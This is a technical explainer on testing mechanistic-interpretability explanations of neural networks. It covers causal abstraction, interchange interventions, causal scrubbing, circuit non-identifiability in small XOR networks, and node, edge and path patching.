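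Noising and denoising would agree in Khemais's example if the researcher measured the output itself. The donor's output is 2 and the receiver's is −1, so the full distance is 3. Noising one component lowers the output from 2 to 0.5, and denoising one raises it from −1 to 0.5. Each changes the output by 1.5, half the full distance, so D and R are both 0.5 and the gap is zero.

The result changes if the researcher records only whether the answer is correct. Noising one component leaves the output positive and the answer unchanged, so D = 0. Denoising one component makes the output positive and restores the answer, so R = 1. The two components therefore act as an OR gate when measured by accuracy, although they act as a sum when measured by output.

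## When does a mismatch show that a description is too fine or too coarse?

An explanation can be right even when noising and denoising give different scores. Suppose an explanation says that either of two heads can copy the right name to the output. This is an OR, so the explanation predicts D = 0 and R = 1 for each head. If patching gives those scores, the gap of −1 supports the explanation. The explanation is wrong if patching gives D = R = 0.5, even though there is no gap, because each head supplies only half of the behaviour.

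The fault to look for is therefore a prediction mismatch. Finding such mismatches systematically requires a rule for turning an explanation into predictions.

### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat the network and the explanation as two causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a mechanism that computes its value from other variables. The network's variables are activations, and the explanation's variables are quantities such as "the repeated name". An *alignment* gives each variable of the explanation its own group of network components and a rule for translating the group's activations into a value of that variable. Some components may not belong to any group.

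The journal version, *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, states the test as an equation:

τ(Solve(Lᵢ)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the explanation and i is an intervention on the network. Solve gives the values of all variables after a run, τ translates network states into the explanation's variables, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the explanation. The equation compares two procedures.

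1. Intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the resulting activations into the explanation's variables.
2. Translate the intervention into the explanation's variables, and work out the consequences there.

If both procedures give the same values for every intervention that the alignment can translate, the explanation is an exact abstraction of the network.

Researchers usually test a description with interchange interventions. They run the network on a *base* input but set one group of components to the activations it has on a *source* input. They do the same with the matching variable in the description, then compare the two outputs. Noising uses a clean base and a corrupted source, and denoising does the reverse.

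The inputs also define the translation rule, which maps the group's activation on each input to the value that the explanation's variable takes on that input. The test can fail before any patching, because no such rule exists if two inputs produce identical activations but the explanation gives them different values. In that case the explanation is over-specified, since it includes a distinction that the components do not encode.

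Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment combines three ways of simplifying a model: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of one variable. They illustrate value merging with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A bird that has learned to peck at red things will peck at a crimson target, but would also have pecked at a scarlet one. "Crimson" is therefore too fine a description of the cause, much like the absolute position of "John" in the IOI circuit.

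Merging values can also go too far, as an example from Geiger and colleagues shows. A small network finds the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. Its three hidden units compute max(x₁ − x₂, 0), max(x₂ − x₁, 0) and x₁ + x₂, and the network outputs half the sum of the three units. Geiger and colleagues drop the third unit, merge the other two into one variable, and reduce that variable to a single bit that records which number is larger. The simplified model outputs x₁ or x₂ depending on the bit.

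The paper presents this as an abstraction of the network, and it gives the right output for every ordinary input, but it fails an interchange intervention. If the base is (3, 1) and the source is (9, 4), the first two hidden units have the values 5 and 0 on the source. Patching them into the base run gives an output of (5 + 0 + 4)/2 = 4.5. The one-bit model predicts 3, because the first number is larger in both inputs. The network uses the size of the difference, so one bit is too coarse.

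### Interchange intervention accuracy

Exact abstraction is all or nothing, so researchers often report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions for which the network and the explanation give the same output. If the base and the source are always the same input, IIA is the share of ordinary inputs on which the network and the explanation agree.

Geiger and colleagues demonstrate a perfect score on a network whose weights they set by hand. The network takes two pairs of shapes, each shape one of three kinds, and should output "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The explanation has one variable for each pair. The network and the explanation give the same answer for all 531,441 ways to choose a base and a separate source for each variable from the 81 possible inputs.

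The S-Inhibition Heads are a less tidy case. The base prompt is "Mary and John … John", so the right answer is "Mary". In a *name-only* explanation, the heads carry the repeated name, and in a *position-only* explanation, they carry the position where that name first occurred. The logit differences are the means Wang and colleagues measured after patching the heads.

| Source | Name-only prediction | Position-only prediction | Logit difference | Network's answer |
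| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mary and John … John | Mary | Mary | 3.55 | Mary |
| John and Mary … John | Mary | John | −0.99 | John |
| John and Mary … Mary | John | Mary | 1.77 | Mary |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | John | −3.16 | John |
| **IIA** | **50%** | **100%** | | |

(This table counts one answer per row, based on the sign of the mean. A real IIA would count individual prompts and would probably be less clear-cut.)

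The position-only explanation gets a perfect IIA score even though it is under-specified. Inverting the name signal alone lowers the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, but "Mary" remains the more likely answer, so the drop does not affect IIA. Geiger and colleagues treat IIA as one case of a more general score, in which the researcher chooses how to compare outputs, which interventions to include and how to average the results. If outputs are compared by logit difference, the position-only explanation is off by 1.78 in the third row and 2.17 in the fourth.

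The choice of interventions matters just as much. Both explanations pass the tests in the first and last rows. The last row uses the most obvious corruption, changing the second "John" to "Mary", so a researcher who used only that corruption would find no difference between the explanations.

### What D and R show about a circuit's boundary

Let S be a whole circuit that is claimed to produce the behaviour by itself. This claim predicts R = D = 1. We can use the earlier interaction formula to interpret each possible result, because R is how much of the behaviour S produces when the rest of the network is corrupted, and 1 − D is how much the rest produces when S is corrupted.

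| R | D | What the rest achieves alone | Reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | Little | The boundary fits the data |
| High | Low | Most of the behaviour | A substitute lies outside the circuit |
| Low | High | Little | A needed partner lies outside the circuit |
| Low | Low | Most of the behaviour | The circuit is mostly unnecessary on these prompts |

As in the "Nobel Peace" example, R can be high even when the circuit omits earlier components, because the saved clean outputs already reflect the effects of those components. A stricter test holds everything outside the circuit at its corrupted values and recomputes the circuit's components from their inputs.

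Like faithfulness and completeness, these scores test which components belong to the circuit, but not the account of what those components do. The formal treatment by Geiger and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. It represents this kind of circuit test with only three variables: the input, the output, and whether the researcher has cut the connections outside the circuit, so the model has no variable for a name or a position.

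*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) offers statistical tests, for six published circuits, of how far each circuit preserves the behaviour, how localised the behaviour is, and whether the circuit is minimal. The minimality test is useful because a circuit padded with irrelevant components can also score R = D = 1, but like the other two tests, it still concerns the circuit's boundary.

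To find faults inside the boundary, a researcher has to patch parts of the circuit and compare the results with the explanation's predictions. The right way to correct the explanation depends on the mismatch.

### Merging two heads

Suppose that, in one explanation, head A detects a repeated name, head B confirms it, and a later head acts only if both do. This explanation predicts an AND, with D = 1 and R = 0 for each head. If patching instead gives D = 0 and R = 1 for each head, and noising both together gives D = 1, the explanation is over-specified, because it describes two necessary steps where the network has two interchangeable parts.

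One way to fix the description is to merge A and B into a single "repeated-name detector", which should have D = R = 1, and does. Another is to keep both heads and replace the AND with an OR, which also fits the data.

The two repairs differ in what they predict. An alignment only translates interventions that cover a variable's whole group, so the merged explanation makes no prediction about patching A alone, which is part of why merging removes the mismatch. That is fine for a simple account of the normal computation, but predicting what happens when one head fails requires keeping the two heads separate.

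The scores also don't show that A and B carry the same information, only that either is enough. One might respond to the name and the other to its position. Patching each head from prompts that change only one of these properties would show which one it responds to.

### Adding a missing partner

Suppose a circuit described as self-sufficient has D = 0.9 and R = 0.1. The low R suggests that it needs a partner outside its boundary. To find the partner, a researcher can denoise the circuit together with each outside component in turn. If a component restores 0.05 by itself but 0.85 together with the circuit, their joint effect is 0.85 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.70, and the component belongs in the explanation. If the circuit needs several partners at once, adding them one at a time may restore nothing, and the researcher will have to try groups.

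To find a substitute when R is high and D is low, the researcher noises the circuit together with one outside component at a time and looks for a combination that breaks the behaviour.

The choice of prompts can hide a missing partner, as in the "Nobel Peace" example when only "Nobel" changes. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a narrow set of prompts generally makes denoising more sensitive and noising less so. They recommend a narrow set for exploring what individual components track. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend noising everything outside it, using a wide set of prompts that varies every variable in the explanation.

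### Splitting a variable

Sometimes a description names the right components but merges two variables into one. Detecting this requires corrupted prompts that change one candidate variable at a time. Heimersheim and Nanda list what different corruptions trace in the IOI task, using the clean prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The table below gives examples from their list and adds how each one affects the two signals in the S-Inhibition Heads.

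| Names in the corrupted prompt | What the corruption traces | Token signal | Position signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| John and Alice … John | Where the network represents names | Same | Same |
| Alice and Mary … Alice | Where the network represents names | Changed | Same |
| John and Mary … Mary | The indirect object's name and position | Changed | Changed |
| Mary and John … Mary | The indirect object's name, but not its position | Changed | Same |
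| Mary and John … John | *Position alone (not among their examples)* | Same | Changed |
| John and Mary … Alice | Whether any name repeats | Absent | Absent |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the relevant components | Absent | Absent |

The fifth row is an addition because their list has no example that changes position alone. They describe such a change, in which the names move but keep their roles as subject and indirect object. However, their example, "Mary and John … Mary", swaps the roles and leaves the indirect object in second place. Anyone using the list to separate the two signals will need to check the example prompts as well as the descriptions.

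Wang and colleagues used prompts of this kind to show that the heads need both variables. The noising-denoising gap would not have revealed this, because a variable can be too coarse even when D and R nearly agree. The logit difference is 3.55 in the clean run, with both signals intact, and −3.16 in the corrupted run, with both inverted, a distance of 6.71. Inverting only position lowers the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, a drop of 4.54, so D = 0.68 for position. Restoring position while the name stays inverted raises it from −3.16 to 1.77, so R = 0.73. The gap is only about −0.06 because the two signals contribute almost additively.

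These prompts show that the heads carry two signals, but not where each one is in the heads' output. Locating them requires patching individual directions, which can create misleading effects.

### Why coarse explanations pass easily

The easiest way to get a perfect score is to treat the whole network as one unit. Noising it reproduces the corrupted run, so D = 1, and denoising it reproduces the clean run, so R = 1. This holds for any network and any behaviour, as long as the clean and corrupted outputs differ.

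IIA has the same weakness. Geiger and colleagues point out that any behaviour fits a model in which the input connects directly to the output, and such a model has no internal variables to test. Their example is LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simpler model to the network's outputs on similar inputs. LIME gives the same explanation for two networks with the same behaviour, however different they are inside.

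Passing a test is stronger evidence for an explanation when more of the results could have contradicted it. With one unit there are only two runs, and their scores are fixed at 0 and 1 by definition. With three units there are eight runs, and the explanation can be wrong about six of them. A finer explanation may therefore be better supported than a coarser one that scores slightly higher.

### Causal scrubbing

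*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, builds this risk into the test. The method makes, all at once, every kind of replacement that should leave the behaviour intact if the explanation being tested is right.

1. Choose a reference input at random and start from the network's output.
2. Look at each component that feeds into the current one. If the explanation gives it a variable, pick another random input on which that variable has the same value as on the reference input. Repeat this step for the component, with the new input as its reference.
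3. If the explanation treats the component as unimportant, take its activation from any random input.
4. Compute the output from all these replaced activations. Repeat for many reference inputs and compare the average performance with that of the original network.

For example, suppose we describe a component as checking whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. Its activation on an input that starts with 8 should then be able to replace its activation on an input that starts with 5.

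Redwood Research tested three claims about a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The first claim was that three heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of open and close parentheses, and the other checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The second and third claims specified how the heads compute these checks. On the scale below, 100% is the original network's loss and 0% is its loss with shuffled labels.

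| Claims tested together | Performance recovered |
| --- | --- |
| First and second | 88% |
| First and third | 84% |
| All three | 72% |

The full explanation scores lowest because it permits the most replacements. A single run can combine activations from up to 51 inputs. Redwood Research concluded that the claims were reasonably accurate but left out some pathways or misidentified some features.

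The method can also help researchers correct an explanation. Redwood Research applied it to induction, in which a network that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts "B" after the next "A". A simple explanation of the induction heads in a two-layer model recovered only 35% of performance. This rose to 86% when the explanation allowed the heads to match three consecutive tokens, let more information reach them from the first layer, and treated three first-layer heads separately. Some of that increase may come from permitting fewer replacements.

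Splitting a computation into more steps usually permits more replacements and makes the test harder, while splitting a variable into more values permits fewer replacements and makes it easier. The S-Inhibition Heads show the second effect. If both name orders are equally common and most sources use unrelated names, replacing only these heads' outputs would give roughly the following results.

| Variable assigned to the heads | Inputs that can replace each other | Expected logit difference |
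| --- | --- | --- |
| Name only | Same repeated name, any position | 1.28 |
| Position only | Same position, any name | 2.45 |
| Name and position | Same name and same position | 3.55 |

The first value is the average of 3.55 and −0.99, and the others come directly from Wang and colleagues' measurements. The test correctly penalises both single-variable explanations for being too coarse. But an explanation that also included the absolute position of "John" would score about 3.55 as well, because the extra distinction only rules out harmless replacements. To detect variables that are too fine, a researcher also has to test a coarser version and see whether it scores equally well.

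Redwood Research lists several other wrong explanations that can pass:

- If two features always occur together in the data, the test cannot tell which one a component detects.
- An explanation that omits components working against the right answer, such as the Negative Name Movers, can seem to account for all of the performance while leaving other parts out.
- Sampling two correlated activations independently can reduce harmful noise, which makes a wrong explanation look better.
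- If no other input in the data shares the relevant value, there is nothing to swap, and the claim goes untested.

Causal scrubbing only tests predictions that the behaviour will stay the same, whereas an interchange intervention can also test a prediction that the output will change in a particular way. Geiger and colleagues note that causal scrubbing uses the explanation only to choose replacement inputs and never intervenes on it. In their framework, causal scrubbing therefore reduces to the same three-variable model as an ordinary circuit test.

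Redwood Research proposes catching incomplete explanations by letting an adversary add whatever details lower an explanation's score most. The scores remain hard to interpret, and one author wrote a few months later that he was confused about what they meant. In a later review, Buck Shlegeris, also an author, still considered the metric the most reasonable one available, but he described the main contribution as negative results about interpretability, which led the team to leave the field. A commenter reported that explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic did well on the test.

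### The flexible-map objection

So far, the alignment has matched variables to whole heads. Researchers can also transform a layer's activations into new coordinates, patch some of those coordinates and transform the result back. For example, distributed alignment search uses interchange interventions to learn a rotation of the activations that gives each variable its own set of directions.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that this approach becomes uninformative if the transformation can be any reversible function, because any algorithm for a task then counts as an abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof assumes that there are countably many possible inputs, that no layer loses information about the input, and that every layer can lead to every output. The network must also have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold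 the algorithm's variables.

Roughly, if a layer retains the whole input, a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's variable from the input and store it in a separate coordinate. After a patch, the inverse map can produce whatever activations make the network output the algorithm's answer. The map does the computation that the explanation attributes to the network, so coarse, fine and wrong explanations all pass the test.

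Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice, using the IOI task and an algorithm with one internal variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern "A and B … A" or "A and B … B". They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on *untrained* models of every size. This result goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

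The maps' success depended on their capacity. On the two-pairs task described earlier, with number vectors in place of shapes, linear maps found the variables in the early layers of a small network but did much worse in the third. Non-linear maps did nearly perfectly in all three layers, so the variables no longer appeared to be confined to the early ones. But one unlikely algorithm, which copies the first item and then computes the answer, stayed near 50% IIA with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their non-linear maps.

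One reply is to restrict the maps, for example to linear ones. In the 410-million-parameter model, the success of linear maps rose with the model's own performance during training, while an eight-layer non-linear map was almost perfectly successful throughout. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps when there is reason to believe the network stores the relevant features linearly. They have no formal justification for preferring linear maps in general, and even these sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy.

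Geiger and colleagues worry that restricting maps to linear ones could exclude real structure, and they cite small recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly. The worry was more hypothetical for large language models in 2025, when *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported no known case of a pretrained LLM representing a causal variable non-linearly. The paper also argues that the restriction on maps is tied to the broader choice of which operations on the network should count as evidence for an explanation.

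Another reply is to test the map on inputs that differ from the training data in ways that shouldn't matter to how the algorithm works. The maps in Sutter and colleagues' main experiments did well on held-out examples, but IIA on the IOI task was low when the training and test sets used different names. The algorithm works the same way whatever the names are, so a map that found the algorithm's variable should work for new ones. Held-out names are therefore a much better test than a random split of the same data.

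An untrained network can also serve as a control. If a map scores as well on random weights as on trained ones, its score is not evidence of what the network learned. By this standard, the eight-layer map's near-perfect IIA on the trained 410-million-parameter model is almost no evidence of what the model learned, while the linear map's score is more informative because it rose during training.

The objection is weaker when researchers patch whole heads, because they have no map to train. They can still overfit by searching through many sets of heads for one that matches the explanation, so they should choose the heads on one set of prompts and test them on another.

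## Can these tests single out one circuit in a network small enough to check fully?

A computer can test every possible circuit in a network with a handful of neurons. Researchers who did this found that many circuits pass. This problem is called *non-identifiability* because the evidence does not identify a single explanation. GPT-2 small has too many possible circuits to test them all, so a researcher who finds one that passes cannot know how many others would pass too.

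### Listing every explanation

Méloux and colleagues trained small MLPs on Boolean functions such as XOR, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. They then searched exhaustively for explanations using two strategies.

- *Where-then-what* first looks for circuits that reproduce the network's output, then for ways to read each circuit as an algorithm.
- *What-then-where* first proposes algorithms, then looks for groups of activations that could carry their variables and checks the match causally.

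Neither strategy gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and each could have more than one valid interpretation. Several algorithms also fitted the network, sometimes in more than one place. The number of valid explanations rose steeply with network size.

Some differences between working circuits are harmless. If a circuit works and k other edges make no difference, adding any subset of them gives a circuit that also works, so there are 2ᵏ versions of the same finding. Relabeling a neuron's values is also harmless. Suppose one neuron computes OR, a second computes NAND (0 only when both inputs are 1), and the output is 1 when both neurons are 1. If we swap the labels 0 and 1 on the second neuron, it computes AND, and the output is 1 when the first neuron is 1 and the second is 0. The algorithm looks different, but the calculation is the same.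 When two circuits share few components, the difference is harder to dismiss, because each circuit implies that different parts of the network matter.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that how much uniqueness matters depends on what the explanation is for. Several explanations can each be good enough to predict or control a network. If understanding a network requires a single explanation, the field may need stricter criteria than the ones they tested.

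A follow-up, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, varied the architecture and training of similar networks. Widening the hidden layers significantly increased the number of equivalent circuits. Methods that encourage sparsity, such as a penalty on the size of the weights, correlated only weakly with uniqueness. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway but their circuits were more redundant, so finding many circuits that pass the tests does not imply that the network has many mechanisms.

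### An XOR network with ten connections

*Which Circuit Is It?* (2026), a series of posts by an author writing as unruly abstractions, applies several tests to one such network. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output logit. A positive logit means 1 and a negative one means 0. The hidden neurons use the tanh function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

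A *node mask* specifies which neurons a subcircuit keeps, and an *edge mask* specifies which connections between them it keeps. The network has 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 connections, so there are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of connections to try. With three neurons per hidden layer, there would be 18 connections and 262,144 sets, and with four, 28 connections and about 268 million sets.

In *How Far Can Observation Take Us?*, the author found several node masks that gave the right answer on all four inputs. Many of them did not contain one another, so padding cannot account for all the alternatives. Each node mask also had several edge masks that worked. Choosing the smallest circuit did not settle the matter, because some had the same number of edges in different arrangements. The author put the edges aside for the time being, kept the most complete edge variant of each node mask, and compared the two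 leading candidates, #34 and #44. (The numbers are just labels.)

Checking whether a subcircuit gets four answers right is a coarse comparison, so the author added noise to the inputs. All the subcircuits then began to disagree with the full network. On the input (0, 0), the logits of #34 seemed to follow the full network less closely than those of #44, but #34 agreed with the network's final answers more often. Inputs far outside the training data, such as (0, 10) in place of (0, 1), did not separate the two candidates either.

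The results also depended on how much noise was added to the training inputs. For this network, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2. A second network, trained with almost none (0.001), produced larger differences between subcircuits, but their ranking depended on the test. Subcircuit #44 did better than #47 on noisy inputs but worse on inputs far from the training data. Some subcircuits outperformed the full network on noisy inputs. Without noise, training constrains the network only at the four corner points, so its behaviour elsewhere may be weak evidence of how it computes XOR.

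The author then intervened on individual neurons to test whether changing a neuron inside the subcircuit affects the subcircuit and the full network in the same way, and whether changing one outside it leaves the full network's output the same.

| Neuron changed | Values within the normal range | Values far outside it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inside the subcircuit | #34 follows the network slightly better than #44 | Most subcircuits pass |
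| Outside the subcircuit | #34 and #44 both pass | Every subcircuit fails |

Extreme values are not very informative. Applied inside the subcircuit, they probably push the tanh neurons to their limits, where all the subcircuits behave alike. Applied outside it, they show that the excluded neurons can affect the output, but not that they do so on normal inputs. Subcircuit #34 did best on average across the four conditions, but its lead was too small to convince the author.

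### Sufficiency, necessity, completeness and independence

The next post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, treats the whole subcircuit as one component and the rest of the network as its *environment*. The author noises and denoises each, which gives four scores. The last column of the table below shows how they correspond to the disruption and recovery scores used earlier.

| Score | Intervention | High when | Equivalent |
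| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sufficiency | Denoise the circuit | The clean output returns | R(circuit) |
| Necessity | Noise the circuit | The clean output disappears | D(circuit) |
| Completeness | Denoise the environment | The clean output does not return | 1 − R(environment) |
| Independence | Noise the environment | The clean output remains | 1 − D(environment) |

The author calculated the scores on the four standard inputs. Several subcircuits had perfect sufficiency, and several had perfect necessity, so neither score separated the leading candidates. Subcircuit #34 had the highest completeness and the highest independence, with no ties on either score.

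This makes #34 the best candidate by these scores, but there is no known correct circuit to check it against. We know that the network computes XOR because the author trained it to, but that doesn't tell us which neurons are responsible. A network with hand-set weights, like the one Geiger and colleagues used, would be a better test of the scores. The sample is also tiny, because four inputs give only 12 ordered pairs of a clean input and a different corrupted one, and the right answer differs between the two inputs in only eight of those pairs. If the scores count only right and wrong answers, one pair could decide the ranking.

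### Why the four scores came apart

Fixing every neuron at its clean or corrupted value would have reduced the four scores to two. Sufficiency would equal independence, and necessity would equal completeness, by the earlier identity R(S) = 1 − D(rest).

The results break this rule, because several subcircuits had perfect sufficiency but only one had the highest independence. If the author used the same input pairs and output measure for all four scores, some neurons must have recomputed after the patch. The posts do not specify which neurons, so recomputation is likely but not established.

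Recomputation would also explain why completeness and independence were the harder tests. Neurons in the second hidden layer take input from every neuron in the first. Patching the circuit overwrites its second-layer neurons, whatever they would have computed. Patching the environment instead makes those neurons recompute from a mixture of clean and corrupted inputs, so the circuit has to produce the right values itself.

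In an invented example of this effect, the circuit contains a₁ in the first layer and a₂ in the second, and the environment contains b₁ and b₂. The output copies a₂. All four neurons are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The circuit wrongly omits b₁, which also feeds a₂.

| How a₂ works | Sufficiency | Necessity | Completeness | Independence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Needs both a₁ and b₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
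| Needs either a₁ or b₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Either rule, with b₁ added to the circuit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Sufficiency and necessity are perfect in every row because both patches overwrite a₂, the only neuron that feeds directly into the output. Independence is 0 when the circuit lacks a partner, and completeness is 0 when it leaves out a substitute. A researcher who measured only D and R for the circuit would get 1 for both and accept the wrong boundary.

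The XOR network has the same weakness. Its output depends only on the two neurons in the second hidden layer, so any circuit that includes both gets perfect sufficiency and necessity scores, even if it omits something important in the first layer. The environment is therefore worth scoring separately whenever later components can recompute.

Subcircuit #44 passed the earlier tests on outside neurons with values in the normal range but scored below #34 on independence. This may be because the independence test replaces the whole environment at once, which can expose outside neurons that back each other up.

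### What do the tied edge variants mean?

After choosing #34, the author returned to its edge variants and found that they all had the same four scores. In some pairs of these variants, each keeps connections that the other omits.

The explanation may describe the edges in more detail than necessary. If so, the network's behaviour depends on which neurons are in the circuit but not on the differences between these variants, and a description in terms of neurons is detailed enough. This is plausible in a tanh network, where a neuron close to its upper or lower limit hardly changes when it loses a connection that supplied a small input.

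The test may also be unable to detect a real difference. Patching a neuron changes the value it sends along all its outgoing connections, including any that a variant omits. If the author patched neurons in the full network, the patched runs would be identical for every variant of #34, because the variants have the same circuit neurons and the same environment neurons. Their scores would then have to tie, whatever effect the connections had. The author does not state whether an omitted connection between two circuit neurons counts as part of the environment. If it does, the scores could differ.

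The tie alone is therefore weak evidence that the edges don't matter. The earlier accuracy test is more informative. Each variant gives the right answer on all four inputs when run by itself, so for any edge that only some variants keep, there is a working circuit without it. Those edges could still change the logits, or two of them could be substitutes for each other.

To check whether the edge-level distinction matters, a researcher could use path patching on one disputed connection at a time in the full network. If the logit stays the same in both clean and corrupted surroundings, and also when the disputed connections are patched together, the distinction is unnecessary for these inputs. If the logit changes, the neuron-level test was too weak. If only the joint patch has an effect, the connections back each other up, and the explanation should include an OR. The author instead suggests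 studying the network's weights rather than its activations.

### What one tiny network can show

The XOR network shows that a circuit with perfect accuracy need not be the only one, and that perfect sufficiency and necessity do not guarantee uniqueness either. This one example cannot show how often large networks have such ties, or whether completeness and independence would usually break them. A different network, or the same one trained differently, could give a different ranking.

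Some evidence suggests that the problem extends to language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports signs of non-identifiability in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of a selected group of neurons in pre-trained language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This suggests that prompts with a clear answer are better for finding a unique circuit, although an exhaustive search within one group does not cover neurons outside it.

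Circuits that pass the same test can also behave differently in other ways. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared the functions of its alternative circuits and found that they were not interchangeable. Researchers therefore need to define equivalence by more than a shared score before they treat circuits with the same score as equivalent.

### When do two interpretations count as the same?

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, published in March 2026, proposes defining two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements either one also implements the other. This definition compares two sets of networks, so it doesn't require choosing one circuit to represent each interpretation.

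Under the definition, an edge variant of #34 that omits a connection implies that we can change the connection's weight without making the explanation false, while a variant that includes the connection may not allow this. The two variants are equivalent only if they permit the same changes, and four equal scores do not establish that.

No one can list every network that implements an interpretation, so the paper estimates equivalence with a measure called *congruity*. It compares networks 1 and 2 as follows.

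1. Make variants of each network by altering components that earlier tests found to be irrelevant to the task. These variants should keep the original interpretation.
2. Measure how different two networks' hidden activations are by how badly a linear map converts one set into the other, in both directions.
3. Let p₁ be the share of trials in which network 1 is at least as close to its own variant as to network 2. Define p₂ in the same way for network 2.
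4. Calculate congruity as 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|.

Congruity is 0 if each network is always closer to its own variants, because p₁ and p₂ are then both 1. It is about 1 if the other network is as close as a variant would be, because p₁ and p₂ are then both about one half. The formula also gives 1 when p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 0, even though network 1 is easy to tell apart from network 2 in that case, so looking at p₁ and p₂ separately is safer.

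The first experiment used transformers that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. The researchers wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. Congruity can therefore detect differences that accuracy misses, and intermediate values can reflect partial similarity.

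They also tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on the IOI task. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium share one circuit and that Pythia models of various sizes share a different one. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. Two of the smaller Pythia models were more similar to GPT-2 than expected, and the researchers could not fully explain why. They made the variants by altering components outside the published circuits, so these results depend on those circuits being roughly right.

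Congruity cannot be used to choose the level of abstraction. The paper defines an interpretation relative to a chosen level because a definition without one leads to unhelpful results. It measures coarseness by *interpretive compression*, the greatest distance between any two networks that implement the same interpretation. Compression is zero when the interpretation is the circuit itself and the alignment is fixed, since only one network implements it. Compression is greatest when the interpretation is a single variable that maps inputs to outputs and any alignment is allowed, because every circuit for the task then implements it.

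The paper proves that the distance between two interpretations is at most the sum of their compressions, the difference between the networks' activations, and some error terms. Similar activations are therefore strong evidence of equivalence only when both compressions are small. For very coarse interpretations, the bound is so loose that even nearly identical activations are weak evidence that the interpretations match.

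## Do the results change when edges or token positions replace whole components?

Patching a neuron in the XOR network changes everything it sends out, which may be why the edge variants had tied scores. Finer patches replace only what one component sends to another, or only a component's output at one token position. The same circuit often scores differently under these finer patches.

### Node patching and edge patching

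*Node patching* overwrites a component's whole output, so every later component reads the new value. *Edge patching* overwrites the output only for one later component. Transformers allow this because each component reads the residual stream, which is a sum of earlier outputs. To corrupt the edge from head A to head B, a researcher subtracts A's clean output from B's input and adds A's corrupted output.

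In a hypothetical network, A feeds two later heads, B and C. The proposed circuit is A feeding B, with C outside it. A researcher tests this by denoising A in the corrupted run and letting the later heads recompute. The logit difference is 4 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and contributions to it are additive.

| Role of C | B adds | C adds | Rest adds | R, whole output of A | R, edge from A to B |
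| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supports the answer | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Opposes the answer | 4 | −2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

In the first row, the node patch makes the circuit look complete, although half of the restored behaviour comes through C. In the second row, the node patch makes the circuit look worse because C's opposing effect lowers the circuit's score. The edge score in that row is perfect partly because C and the rest of the network happen to cancel out.

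Noising everything outside the circuit would stop this leak by overwriting C. But the leak returns if C is in the circuit for another reason, such as carrying a signal from another head. C then recomputes its output, reading A's clean output through an edge outside the circuit.

### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, familiar from the "Nobel Peace" circuit, and used it to build the IOI circuit. They patched the paths from one head, the sender, to one or more later components, the receivers.

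1. Run the network on the original prompt and on an altered one, and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender set to its altered value and all other heads frozen at their original values. Record what the receivers would now compute.
3. Run the original prompt once more with only the receivers set to the recorded values, and measure the output.

Freezing the other heads blocks any route through them. The MLPs still recompute, so a "direct" effect in this procedure can include one that travels through an MLP.

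Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching to distinguish *mediation* from *amplification*. In mediation, component A affects the output only through component B. In amplification, A affects the output directly, while B takes input from A and strengthens or weakens the signal.

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in both cases. Under mediation, all 3 come from B, which depends on A's signal. Under amplification, A adds 1 directly and B adds 2 after reading A. Noising either head lowers the output in both networks, so both would give the same list of important heads. Noising only the path from A to the output, with B frozen, changes nothing under mediation but removes 1 under amplification. An explanation of the mediation network must therefore have two steps in sequence, whereas under amplification A produces a weak version of the behaviour by itself and B adjusts its strength.

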